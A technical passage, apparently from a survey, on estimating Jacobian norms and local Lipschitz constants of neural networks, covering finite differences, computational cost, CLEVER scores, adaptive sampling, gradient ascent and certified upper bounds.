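| Medical | 5.95 | 0.0056 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 0.0032 | 230 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as an order of magnitude, although it is two to three orders of magnitude, and mention the higher dimension as a reason for it. Sampling random directions can easily produce a gap this large. Even with 3,072 inputs, the best of 1,000 random directions would underestimate the top eigenvalue of a rank-one matrix by a factor of about 260, and the error grows with image size.

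They emphasize that both methods rank the medical images as the more sensitive case, and conclude that the metric is suitable for auditing models behind an interface, but this is weak evidence. With two collections, random guessing would get the order right half the time, and the gap between them shrank from a factor of 8.2 to 1.75. The two ratios also differ by a factor of more than four, so no single correction would fix the estimates. Such an underestimate would also invalidate any safe radius computed from it.

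Power iteration finds the top direction efficiently, but each round needs both a JVP and a VJP, and finite differences can efficiently supply only the JVP. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* replaces the JVP in each round with a central difference. The VJP still requires either derivatives or an estimate of the full Jacobian, which takes n + 1 queries.

### One difference along the gradient

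A single finite difference is enough if one already knows the right direction. For a function with one output, such as the loss, that direction is the gradient, and the derivative along it equals the gradient's length. This finite difference is useful in training, even though computing the gradient already gives its length.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, wanted to add the squared norm of the loss gradient to the training objective. To reduce such a penalty, training needs its derivative with respect to the weights, which normally means differentiating through the backward pass that computed the gradient. This double backpropagation is slow for large networks. Their alternative has three steps:

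1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x by an ordinary backward pass, and divide it by its length to get a direction d.
2. Treat d as a constant, and compute the penalty as ((loss at x + hd − loss at x)/h)².
3. Differentiate this expression with respect to the weights by another ordinary backward pass.

For attacks that change every pixel a little, d consists of the signs of the gradient's entries, each divided by √n, and the difference measures the l1 norm of the gradient, up to the factor √n. In the 2019 experiments, the method was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for handwritten digits and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. It made the penalty practical on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, where training took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without the penalty.

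Finlay and Oberman (2021) also varied the step in the journal version. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 without an attack and with attacks that change each pixel value by at most 2/255 or 8/255.

| Penalty | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% |
| Double backpropagation | 12.6% | 34.0% | 80.4% |
| h = 0.0001 | 39.7% | 51.0% | 84.2% |
| h = 0.001 | 25.8% | 38.8% | 78.7% |
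| h = 0.01 | 14.5% | 26.5% | 69.9% |
| h = 0.1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% |
| h = 1 | 5.5% | 45.9% | 83.9% |

In exact arithmetic, the smallest step should come closest to double backpropagation, but it did much worse, probably because of rounding. A step of 0.1 even beat double backpropagation in all three columns. Finlay and Oberman attribute this to the truncation error, which grows with the amount by which the loss can exceed its linear prediction within a distance h. A penalty on the finite difference therefore also discourages sudden increases nearby. In the small network at (0.94, 0.94), the exact gradient gives a slope of 1.41, and penalizing it would leave the steep corner unchanged. A finite difference with a step of 0.05 gives 10.54, so penalizing it would flatten the corner. A step of 1 is apparently too large to control the slope where the attacks take place.

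Later work has applied finite differences to larger models and higher derivatives. According to Mikulski and Uhl, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced exact JVPs with finite differences in a generative model with a billion parameters, which made that computation about twice as fast. In Mikulski and Uhl's own 2026 experiments on plate bending, which involves fourth derivatives, finite differences in 64-bit arithmetic matched the accuracy of automatic differentiation in a third of the time and less than a fifth of the memory. In 32-bit arithmetic they were faster still, but the solution's error roughly doubled, because rounding errors in a fourth derivative grow with 1/h⁴.

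## The cost of evaluating Jacobians at many inputs

The norm at one input takes little computation, but describing a model takes norms at many inputs. The total cost is roughly

number of inputs × passes per input × cost per pass,

and the memory available on the machine sets a separate limit. The methods of the last two sections differ in cost by factors of a thousand or more, so even a rough count is enough to choose between them.

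### Counting passes on ImageNet

In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) tracked the largest Jacobian norm among sampled inputs as image classifiers trained. Their largest dataset was ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so its Jacobian is a 1,000 × 150,528 matrix, which takes up 602 MB in 32-bit form. The Jacobians for all the training images would fill about 771 terabytes, but a program can discard each one after computing its norm.

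For a classifier with 1,000 outputs and a dataset of 1.2 million images, computing the full Jacobian in reverse mode takes 1,000 vector-Jacobian products (VJPs) per image, or 1.2 billion in total. Twenty rounds of power iteration take 20 Jacobian-vector products and 20 VJPs per image, or 48 million passes. A single random projection per image takes 1.2 million passes. For comparison, training for 90 epochs (passes through the dataset) takes about 108 million gradient computations, one per image per epoch.

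If one ordinary run of the network takes one unit of compute, a backward pass to the input takes about one more. Training needs about one further unit for the derivatives with respect to the weights, which makes about three units per image in each epoch, or 270 over 90 epochs. A full Jacobian takes about 1,001 units, since all its VJPs share one forward run. Power iteration takes about 80 units if every pass repeats the forward run and 41 if the program keeps the intermediate results. One projection takes 2.

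By this estimate, evaluating full Jacobians for the whole dataset takes nearly four times as much computation as training the network. Power iteration takes 15% to 30% as much as training, and one projection takes less than 1%.

Khromov and Singh describe the calculation at a single checkpoint as "almost as expensive as one entire training run". They compare 1.2 million Jacobians with about 106,000 gradient evaluations, a ratio of 11. Each gradient evaluation covers a batch of 1,024 images, while each Jacobian covers one image but needs 1,000 backward passes. These factors almost cancel, so the ratio is also 11 when counted in single-image passes. Each Jacobian pass needs less computation than a training pass, which reduces the ratio to about 4, so their description is slightly too optimistic.

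For some networks, the Jacobian can be computed with fewer VJPs than there are outputs. The last layer of a ResNet18 is a linear map W from 512 features to the 1,000 logits, so the Jacobian of the logits is W times the Jacobian of the features. Computing it this way takes 512 VJPs and one matrix multiplication instead of 1,000 VJPs.

Computing the spectral norm of a stored Jacobian also takes time. Khromov and Singh found PyTorch's standard routine slow for large matrices, so they wrote their own power iteration for batches of them. It was almost ten times as fast in some cases, but it speeds up only the norm computation, and computing the Jacobian still takes 1,000 VJPs.

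### Batching and memory

Graphics cards are most efficient when they process many items at once. One can batch the inputs, as in training, and can also batch the output directions by backpropagating several of them together after a single forward pass.

Batching the directions takes a lot of memory. The early layers of a ResNet50 each produce about 800,000 numbers per image. The backward pass needs a derivative for each of these numbers and each direction, so 1,000 directions take 3.2 GB for one such layer and one image, or 51 GB for 16 images. *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) reports that, with 1,000 outputs, a method that computes all rows of the Jacobian in parallel ran out of memory on all 13 architectures tested.

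Processing the directions in chunks reduces the memory needed, and PyTorch's `jacrev` has a `chunk_size` argument for this. Chunks of 50 reduce the 3.2 GB to 160 MB but require 20 batched backward passes instead of one. Larger chunks save time only until the card is fully occupied, so it makes sense to increase the chunk size until the time per direction stops falling. Jaca and colleagues similarly processed the tokens of a text in chunks.

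The intermediate values that reverse mode stores can also fill the memory when a network is deep. Recomputation avoids this by keeping the values of only a few layers and calculating the others again during the backward pass, which takes about one extra forward run. In training, this adds about a third to the computation. For a full Jacobian it adds much less, because all directions in a chunk share the recomputed values. With chunks of 50, 1,000 VJPs need only 20 extra forward runs, which adds about 2%. However, only smaller chunks reduce the 3.2 GB of derivatives. Forward mode doesn't need recomputation, since a JVP can discard each layer's values once the next layer has used them.

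### Sampling fewer inputs

Testing fewer inputs also saves computation, and it works well for estimating the mean norm. If the norms have standard deviation s, the mean over n random inputs has a standard error of s/√n, however large the full dataset is. But the maximum norm may depend on a single input, which a small sample will probably miss.

For the small network, the mean spectral norm takes far fewer points to estimate than the maximum. Over the square, the norm has a mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77, so with 100 random points the standard error is 7% of the mean. But the chance that any of those points lands in the steep corner is only 12%, so the sampled maximum will usually be 1.414, a tenth of the true value. A 95% chance of hitting the corner requires about 2,400 points.

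Khromov and Singh computed Jacobian norms for a ResNet50 on a fixed random subset of 200,000 ImageNet images, at 11 checkpoints in each of three training runs. To estimate the error from subsampling, they computed the norms for a trained ResNet18 on the whole training set, then drew 1,000 random subsets of each size they tested and recorded the largest norm in each subset.

| Images in the subset | Average maximum | Standard deviation | Shortfall from the full maximum |
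|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 | 23.7 | 20.9% |
| 100,000 | 235.0 | 23.5 | 15.7% |
| 200,000 | 249.3 | 21.2 | 10.5% |
| 300,000 | 257.0 | 18.9 | 7.8% |
| 400,000 | 262.2 | 16.9 | 5.9% |

The maximum over the whole training set was about 279. A subset of 200,000 images has about a one in six chance of including the image that produced this maximum. Increasing the subset from 50,000 to 200,000 images reduced the standard deviation of the maximum by only a tenth, whereas it would halve the standard error of a mean.

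In Khromov and Singh's table, the standard deviation at 200,000 images is 8.5% of the estimate, and the estimate is too low by 10.5% on average. These figures don't support their statement in the main text that the variance of subsampling "seems minimal". An error of this size hardly matters if the norm grows many times larger during training, and using the same subset at every checkpoint makes the comparison between checkpoints fairer. But the error could easily reverse the order of two models whose maxima differ by 5%.

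The full dataset is itself a sample. If someone collected another 1.2 million images from the same source, the chance that they would include one with a larger norm than any in the first set would be one half. (This assumes that the network had trained on neither set.)

To find the largest norm, a rough estimate at every input is often better than an exact norm at a few. One could estimate the norm for each of the 1.2 million images with ten random projections, then compute full Jacobians for the 10,000 images with the largest estimates. The first step takes 12 million VJPs and the second takes 10 million, together less than a fiftieth of the 1.2 billion needed to compute full Jacobians for all the images. This method can still miss the image with the largest norm, because its estimate may be too low by chance. If one direction dominates that image's Jacobian, there is a 2% chance that the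 estimated squared norm is less than 30% of the true one. A few rounds of power iteration could replace the random projections in the first step.

### Transformers

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for individual layers of language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers between layers. They computed a 4,096 × 4,096 Jacobian at each layer for each of 1,000 text passages. Each matrix takes up 67 MB, so all 32,000 would fill about 2.1 terabytes. They extracted statistics such as the Frobenius norm from each matrix and averaged the matrices of each layer, so the analysis didn't rely on the full collection. In 64-bit precision, the running sum for one layer needs only 134 MB.

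The norm of an average Jacobian can be smaller than the average of the individual norms, because sensitivities in different directions partly cancel. In the small network, the matrices with rows (0, 0), (1, −1) and with rows (1, 1), (0, 0) each have a spectral norm of 1.414, but their average has a norm of 0.707. A method that averages to save memory should therefore compute each norm first.

The matrices are this small because Fernando and Guitchounts passed only the last token's vector through each layer. Attention could therefore use only that token, so these Jacobians don't measure how a change to one token affects the others.

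Including those effects makes the matrix far too large to store, and its size grows with the square of the number of tokens. The attention Jacobian that filled 9 terabytes for 1,000 tokens would fill 90 terabytes at 3,096 tokens, the context length Jaca and colleagues set, but each vector in their power iteration would take only 19 MB. They ran all their experiments on a Tesla T4, a modest graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

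### Measured running times

Pass counts predict running times only roughly. Zhang and colleagues timed several measures of robustness on 500 images from the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, averaging over five runs. The table gives the times relative to CLEVER, a score introduced by Weng and colleagues in 2018. CLEVER uses the margin's gradient at random points around each image. The PGD attack repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the loss, while the CW attack searches for a small change that alters the prediction.

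| Measure | ResNet18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | 1 | 1 |
| PGD attack | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| CW attack | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Fisher norm, with gradients | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Fisher norm, from outputs alone | 2.7 | 9.2 |

The Fisher norm with gradients took longer than either attack, so computing a norm is not necessarily faster than attacking the model. Part of the reason is that the Fisher norm needs one gradient per class, or 100 per image, while the PGD attack used 20 steps with one gradient each. From these counts, the norm should take 5 times as long as PGD, but it took 3.2 times as long on the ResNet18 and 1.3 times as long on the transformer. Zhang and colleagues say that limited memory also slowed the Fisher norm, because they had to split its random directions into small batches. The version that uses only outputs was fast on the ResNet18, but as the previous section showed, its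 result there was 230 times smaller than the one with gradients.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the running time of their algorithms is proportional to TdK for d inputs, K classes and T rounds of power iteration. This counts only the matrix arithmetic after the K gradients are known. Computing those gradients usually takes most of the time, so a faster eigenvalue routine makes little difference to the total.

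### Faster JVPs for piecewise affine networks

JVPs of ReLU networks can be computed without automatic differentiation. The method of Balestriero and Baraniuk records which ReLUs are on at x and then freezes every ReLU in its recorded state, on or off. The frozen network is affine everywhere, and its Jacobian is J(x). Its output at v minus its output at zero is therefore J(x)v.

At (1, 0.95), in the steep corner of the small network, the frozen network is f1 = 10(x1 + x2) − 17.1 and f2 = x1 − x2. Its output is (−7.1, 1) at v = (1, 0) and (−17.1, 0) at zero. The difference is (10, 1), the same JVP that forward mode gave earlier. To compute this, the program puts x, v and zero into one batch and replaces each ReLU with a version that uses its on or off state at x for all three inputs.

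The theorem in the 2021 paper instead gives the JVP as f(x) minus the frozen network's output at v − x. This has a sign error, as the second input should be x − v. In the example, the theorem's formula gives (29, −0.9). The implementation the paper describes uses x, v and zero, and is correct.

In these 2021 tests, the method was on average about twice as fast as the best alternative in TensorFlow. A recurrent network had a speed-up of 6 to 7, which raises this average considerably. The speed-up for the three ResNets was only 1.1 to 1.5. The method cannot handle the softmax in a transformer's attention layers because softmax is not piecewise affine.

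Freezing is most useful when one needs many JVPs at the same input x, as in power iteration, because the states at x need to be found only once. Current versions of JAX and PyTorch have a `linearize` function that avoids the same repeated work, including for smooth networks. It runs the network once at x and returns a function that computes J(x)v for any v.

Balestriero and Baraniuk also timed estimates on a UNet, a network whose output is an image. The Jacobian of such a network would take up 155 GB for an image with 196,608 values. They computed 100 JVPs along random directions for one image, enough for a rough Frobenius norm, in 0.013 seconds. Ten steps of an iterative method for finding the largest eigenvalue took 3.12 seconds for 100 images. At that rate, 1.2 million images would take about ten hours. Estimating the spectral norm would take roughly twice as long, because it requires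 VJPs as well as the JVPs used in this method.

### The methods compared

The table applies to a classifier with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 outputs, such as a ResNet50 on ImageNet. The memory column gives the size of the Jacobian or of one input-sized vector, not counting the network's intermediate values.

| Method | Passes per image | Passes for 1.2 million images | Memory per image | What it returns |
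|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one margin | 1 VJP | 1.2 million | 0.6 MB | Exact sensitivity of that margin |
| One random projection | 1 VJP | 1.2 million | 0.6 MB | Unbiased but noisy estimate of the squared Frobenius norm |
| Power iteration, 20 rounds | 20 JVPs and 20 VJPs | 48 million | 0.6 MB | Lower bound on the spectral norm, usually close |
| Finite differences along 100 random directions | 101 runs | 121 million | 0.6 MB | Noisy estimate of the Frobenius norm, without gradients |
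| Full Jacobian, reverse mode | 1,000 VJPs | 1.2 billion | 602 MB | Exact Frobenius and spectral norms |
| Full Jacobian, forward mode | 150,528 JVPs | 181 billion | 602 MB | Exact Frobenius and spectral norms |
| Full Jacobian, forward differences | 150,529 runs | 181 billion | 602 MB | Approximate norms, without gradients |

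## Searching a region for the largest norm

There are four main ways to search a region for its largest Jacobian norm. Uniform sampling, adaptive sampling and optimization all give lower bounds on the local Lipschitz constant. A method based on extreme value theory gives an estimate of the constant, which can be too low or too high.

### What uniform samples prove

The simplest search is to draw N inputs independently and uniformly from the region, compute the Jacobian norm at each, and keep the largest value, M. How much of the region can have a norm above M?

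Choose a fraction q in advance, and let T be the part of the region with the highest norms, with exactly a fraction q of the volume. If at least one sample lands in T, then M is at least as high as every norm outside T, so at most a fraction q of the region exceeds M. The claim can therefore fail only if all N samples miss T, which has probability (1 − q)^N. Setting this probability equal to d and solving for q gives the guarantee:

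with confidence 1 − d, at most a fraction 1 − d^(1/N) of the region has a norm above the sampled maximum.

For 95% confidence, the fraction is about 3/N. The small network's steep corner covers 0.125% of the square, so the probability that N samples all miss it is 0.99875^N.

| Samples | Share of the region that may exceed the maximum (95% confidence) | Chance of missing the steep corner |
|---|---|---|
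| 100 | 2.95% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 29% |
| 2,396 | 0.125% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.0004% |

The guarantee holds for any network and any number of inputs, but it limits only the volume of the untested part, not the norms there. If the 9 in the formula for f1 were 9 million, the norm in the corner would be about 12.7 million, and every sample outside the corner would give the same result. Bounding the norms between samples would require a limit on how fast the norm can change, and a ReLU network has no such limit because its norm can jump between nearby inputs.

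Volume is also a poor measure of importance when there are many inputs. In a box with 20 inputs, a smaller box with half the side length in every direction takes up less than a millionth of the volume. Nazarov and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark that used 500,000 uniform samples, and that many samples would have a 62% chance of missing the smaller box entirely.

The derivation does not require the distribution to be uniform. Suppose 10,000 held-out images are drawn independently from the same source as the images the model will receive in use. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of the images from that source have a Jacobian norm above the sampled maximum. This bound is often more useful than the one for uniform sampling, but it does not cover an attacker, who does not draw images from that source.

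### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues object to the plain sampled maximum that nobody knows how far it falls short of the true one. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), estimates the shortfall from the way sampled maxima vary. For an image x with predicted class c and a rival class j, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Form the margin g = fc − fj, and choose the dual norm q for the norm p that measures input changes.
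2. Draw a batch of points uniformly from the ball of radius R around x.
3. Compute the q-norm of the margin's gradient at each point by backpropagation, and keep only the largest value in the batch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many batches.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima by maximum likelihood, and take its location parameter a as the estimate of the margin's local Lipschitz constant.
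6. Return the smaller of g(x)/a and R.

The last step computes the safe radius from the first section, using *a* in place of the true constant. If the attack may target any class, the algorithm runs once for each rival class and returns the smallest score.

The fit relies on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution that is not a single point, that limit belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. Its distribution function is

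G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a,

with scale b and shape c. Since no gradient norm exceeds the local Lipschitz constant, Weng and colleagues identify the upper end a with that constant.

In all their 2018 experiments, they used a radius of 5 and 500 batches of 1,024 points, or 512,000 gradients per image and rival class. On their graphics card, one batch took 5 seconds for a ResNet50, so a full score took about 42 minutes. They found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes an implementation in a widely used Python library, where `clever_t` computes the score for one rival class and `clever_u` computes the minimum over all of them.

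The radius should be chosen carefully, even when a default is available. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. With a Euclidean radius of 5 around an ImageNet image, practically every sample is more than 4.99 away from the image, while the average score for a ResNet50 with random rival classes was 0.30. The score therefore describes the network within 0.3 of the image using gradients measured about 17 times as far away. Norms tend to be lower near data, which would make such a score cautious, but this is not guaranteed. In the maximum norm, a radius of 5 on a pixel scale of width 1 reaches far beyond any valid image, and the published algorithm does not clip the samples to the valid range.

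Samples near the surface also rarely lie far from the center along any given direction. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier becomes steep beyond a plane 0.1R from the image, where R is the ball's radius. An attacker can reach the steep part with a step of 0.1R straight toward the plane, but a uniform sample from the ball lands there with probability about one in 70 million.

### Why the fit can fail

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the observed batch maxima with the fitted distribution. The test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution at the 5% level for at least 98% of the estimates on ten of their eleven networks, and for between 93.3% and 98.2% on the eleventh, a digit classifier with bounded ReLUs.

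This is weaker support than it looks. If the distribution were exactly right and its parameters known in advance, the test would reject 5% of the fits by chance. For many networks it rejected none, probably because the parameters were estimated from the same maxima used in the test, which makes the standard test too lenient. The test also checks the fit only within the range of the data, and a usually lies above that range.

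For ReLU networks the theorem does not apply at all, strictly speaking. In an appendix, Weng and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer of U ReLUs and d inputs, the gradient norm takes at most

C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

different values, where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the U ReLUs. (Their theorem calls the resulting distribution function piecewise linear, but the proof correctly shows that it is piecewise constant.) Deeper ReLU networks also have finitely many linear pieces and so finitely many norms. When the largest value has a positive probability, the maximum of a growing sample eventually equals that value, and no rescaling produces any of the three families.

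With 100 ReLUs and 10 inputs, the formula allows about 19 trillion values, so the distribution can look continuous in half a million samples. In the small network, it is visibly discrete. If we sample the square in batches of 1,024, the largest gradient norm of the margin is 2 in 28% of batches, 14.14 in 25% and 14.21 in 47%, a pattern that no reverse Weibull distribution resembles. With ten batches of 100, there is a 29% chance that no sample hits the corner. All ten maxima are then 2, which is seven times too small, and fitting a distribution to them cannot improve the estimate.

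Smooth networks avoid this problem, but when they have many inputs, the largest sampled norm approaches the true maximum slowly. Suppose the norm has a single rounded peak of height L inside the region. Near the peak, the norm falls with the square of the distance, so the inputs with norms above L − s fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to s^(n/2), where n is the number of inputs. The reverse Weibull shape parameter c is then n/2, and the gap between L and the largest of N sampled norms shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/n). Other smooth networks may not have a reverse Weibull limit even if their norms are bounded, because some bounded distributions lead to a Gumbel limit.

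Taking ten times as many samples reduces the gap by 90% with two inputs, but by only 0.15% with 3,072. In the second case, the standard deviation of the batch maxima is less than a thousandth of their distance from L, so the end point has to be estimated from values bunched tightly far below it. Real norms do not follow one quadratic across a whole ball, but there is little reason to expect a fit to 500 maxima to do better on a more complicated shape.

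Weng and colleagues suggest starting with a small number of batches and doubling it until the score stays roughly the same. This controls the random variation in the fit but cannot reveal a steep patch that no sample has hit. In the small network, the score would stay constant through every doubling until a sample landed in the corner.

The location parameter a is never below the largest batch maximum, because the fitted distribution gives zero probability to anything above a. It can still be lower or higher than the true constant, so it is not a bound in either direction. The score therefore isn't a certificate, because the proof of the safe radius, including the short version in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), requires the true maximum. In the 2018 tests, an attack succeeded within the supposedly safe distance for up to a quarter of the images on one network. Gradient masking can also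 make the score misleading. Luo and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that such methods scale well and often give tight estimates but do not provide formal certificates.

### Adaptive sampling

Uniform sampling samples flat parts of a region as densely as steep ones. Dividing the region into equal boxes and taking the same number of samples from each hardly helps. With 250 samples in each quarter of the square, the chance of missing the steep corner is 28.6%, the same as with 1,000 samples spread over the whole square. Nazarov and colleagues tested such a division and found no particular relation between the number of boxes and the error. Dividing each of d inputs into k parts also produces k^d boxes, which even for a small image is more than any computer could visit.

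Their 2025 method instead lets the results so far decide where to sample next. It borrows a rule from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each part of the region is a machine, and its score is

s_max + c · s_σ · √(ln(t + 1)/s_n).

Here s_max is the largest norm found in that part, s_n is the number of samples taken there, s_σ measures how much those norms vary, and t is the number of samples taken so far. (The paper calls s_σ the variance, but only a standard deviation has the same units as s_max.) A part with ten samples or fewer has an infinite score, so every new part gets eleven samples before the formula applies.

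The search begins with the whole region as a single part. In each round, it draws one uniform sample from the part with the highest score. When the round number is a power of a chosen base, which was 2 in the experiments, it also splits the highest-scoring part in two by halving its longest side. A run of 60,000 samples makes 15 splits and ends with 16 parts. These can divide the region finely when there are two inputs, but with the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, at least 769 of the sides remain uncut.

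The exploration constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is small, the search keeps returning to the part with the largest norm so far, and if c is large, it spends more samples on parts it has rarely visited or whose norms vary a lot. A poor choice may make the search ignore the part that contains the maximum for a long time. Nazarov and colleagues used c = 10 but say it is unclear what to choose without some idea of the gradients. They suggest taking a few samples first and setting c according to the mean and standard deviation of the norms.

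On the small network, no value of c helps. Suppose the first split separates the left and right halves of the square. In the right half, the spectral norm is 1.414 everywhere except in the steep corner, and the first eleven samples there have only a 3% chance of hitting that corner. (Early splits can raise the number of samples to a few dozen.) If they all miss, s_σ is zero and the score stays at 1.414 for any c. In the left half, the norm is 0 over half the area and 1.414 over the rest, so s_σ is positive and the score is always above 1.414. The search will therefore probably never return to the right half.

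Nazarov and colleagues argue that the estimate converges to the true constant because the search samples every point of the region with positive probability, but here the search stops sampling half of the region. Their claim that the method is asymptotically optimal relies on known results about bandit rules and gives no guarantee for a finite number of samples. In a network with many ReLUs, the norms in a part are rarely all equal, so the failure should be less extreme. The rule still favours parts where the norm varies, and it works best when moderately high norms surround the highest one and lead the search to it.

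A simple safeguard is to draw every tenth sample uniformly from the whole region. Of 60,000 samples, 6,000 would then be uniform, and with 95% confidence the norm would exceed their maximum in at most 0.05% of the region. The samples that the rule chooses can only raise this maximum. With or without the safeguard, the result is a lower bound on the largest norm in the region, because it is the norm of the Jacobian at an input in that region.

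### Why gradient ascent on the norm stalls

A more directed search starts at some input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that increases the norm fastest. This works for a smooth network, although it requires second derivatives. Luo and colleagues used the optimizer Adam in this way to check the Lipschitz constants of common activation functions, such as 1/4 for the sigmoid. The search may stop at a local maximum, but the norm it finds is still a lower bound on the largest norm.

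In a ReLU network, the Jacobian norm is constant on each linear piece, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient ascent never moves. The task is to find the piece with the largest norm, which *LipBaB* (2021) notes is equal to the Lipschitz constant.

One could search over the pieces directly. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) describes each piece by its activation pattern, a list of zeros and ones showing which ReLUs are off or on. The Jacobian is then the product of the weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of these values between each pair of layers. Its norm is a lower bound only if some input in the region produces the pattern. For instance, on the ball of radius 0.3 around (0.8, 0.3), switching on h3 in the formula would give a norm of 14.14, but no input in the ball switches it on, and the true constant is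 1.414. Checking which patterns can occur requires solving an integer program, which is much harder than running gradient ascent.

### Maximizing a difference quotient

Gradient ascent can still work if it maximizes the ratio that defines the local Lipschitz constant,

Q(x, y) = ‖f(y) − f(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖.

This ratio depends on the outputs, which change continuously even where the Jacobian is constant, so it can have a useful gradient where the norm's gradient is zero.

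In the small network, the points x = (0.85, 0.9) and y = (0.85, 1) both lie in the piece where the Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the ratio is 1. The gradient of the Jacobian's norm is zero at both points, but the gradient of Q with respect to y points in the direction (1, 0), because turning the line from x to y towards the diagonal increases the ratio. A step of length 0.1 moves y to (0.95, 1), inside the steep corner, and raises the ratio to 4.60. The gradient now points along the diagonal, and the next step, cut off at the edge of the square, moves y to (1, 1) and raises the ratio to 6.38.

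Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, used this idea early on to compare training methods. They held x fixed at a test image and moved y within the attacker's limit, a maximum-norm distance of ε from x. They modelled the search on the PGD attack, taking ten steps of size ε/5, but increased the ratio instead of the loss. They measured the output change as the sum of the absolute changes in the logits and averaged the final ratios over the test images.

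At ten gradients per image, the search could process all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 100,000 gradients, a fifth of what one CLEVER score takes with the settings above. On CIFAR-10, the average ratio was 426 for a network with ordinary training and 26 for one with adversarial training. Each ratio is a lower bound, so a low average can mean either that a network is smoother or that the search did worse on it. A gap this large is unlikely to come from the search alone, but small differences between networks could. The average also doesn't show how high the ratio gets on the worst image.

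With x fixed at (0.95, 0.93), the largest ratio over all y in the square is 11.86, because part of the line between the two points always lies outside the steep corner. If x can also move, both points can enter the corner and the ratio reaches 14.14. A safe radius around x requires only the largest ratio for the margin with x held fixed, because the proof in the first section only compares x with other points. But the ascent gives only a lower bound on that ratio.

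*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) runs into this limit. The paper blends an accurate classifier with a robust one and proves that the blend is robust at an image if, among other conditions, a radius computed from the robust classifier's local Lipschitz constant is at least ε. It estimates the constant with a PGD search, as Yang and colleagues did, but for the probabilities instead of the logits. If the search underestimates the constant, the radius will be too large, and the condition can appear to hold when it does not. The estimates support the paper's broader point that a robust network's constant is not large, but they cannot verify the condition for a particular image.

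The ascent can also stall. While x and y are in the same linear piece, the ratio depends only on the direction from x to y, so nothing guides y towards a steeper piece further away. At best, the search finds the direction that the Jacobian at x stretches most, which power iteration finds more directly. Around (0.8, 0.3), both singular values are equal, so the ratio is 1.414 in every direction. The search should therefore start from many points y, including some at the edge of the region. It cannot start at y = x, where the ratio is 0/0.

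As with finite differences, every ratio is a lower bound once corrected for rounding. This holds even if the region is not convex or the gradients that guided the search were wrong, because the ratio uses only outputs.

In a convex region, one can often improve the bound after the ascent with little extra computation by evaluating the norm at a few dozen points along the segment between x and y and keeping the largest. By the segment argument from the first section, some point on that segment has a norm at least as large as the ratio, or arbitrarily close to it. In the example that ended with a ratio of 6.38, the last 40% of the segment from (0.85, 0.9) to (1, 1) lies in the steep corner, where every point has a norm of 14.14, the true constant of the whole square.

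## How sampled estimates compare with the true worst case

If a search of the small network over the whole square misses the steep corner, the largest spectral norm it finds is 1.41. The true local Lipschitz constant is 14.14, and the simplest certified upper bound is 18.11. Someone who knew only the sampled maximum and the upper bound could place the constant anywhere between them, and they differ by a factor of almost 13.

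Here the upper bound is much closer to the true worst case than the sampled maximum is. In deep networks, upper bounds can be too high by dozens of orders of magnitude, and the sampled maximum may then be the better estimate. Checking its accuracy requires networks small enough for an exact calculation.

### Three ways to prove an upper bound

The figure of 18.11 is the product of the spectral norms of the small network's two weight matrices. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so a network cannot stretch an input change by more than this product. The first matrix has rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1) and norm 2, and the second has rows (1, 0, 9) and (0, 1, 0) and norm 9.06. The product is too high because the first layer produces its largest output along (1, 0, 1), while the second layer is most sensitive along (1, 0, 9).

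Such mismatches compound with depth. Luo and colleagues restate a 2018 estimate by Virmaux and Scaman. Under that estimate, if the layers' main directions were random and independent, the true constant of an L-layer network would be about the product divided by π^(L−1). For 50 layers, the product would be too high by a factor of about 10²⁴. The layers of a trained network are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

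Bound propagation also uses the region. It starts from the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a range for the number entering each ReLU. A ReLU is always on if its range is entirely positive and always off if its range is entirely negative. Otherwise, its slope may be anything from 0 to 1. A backward pass turns these slopes into a range for each entry of the gradient.

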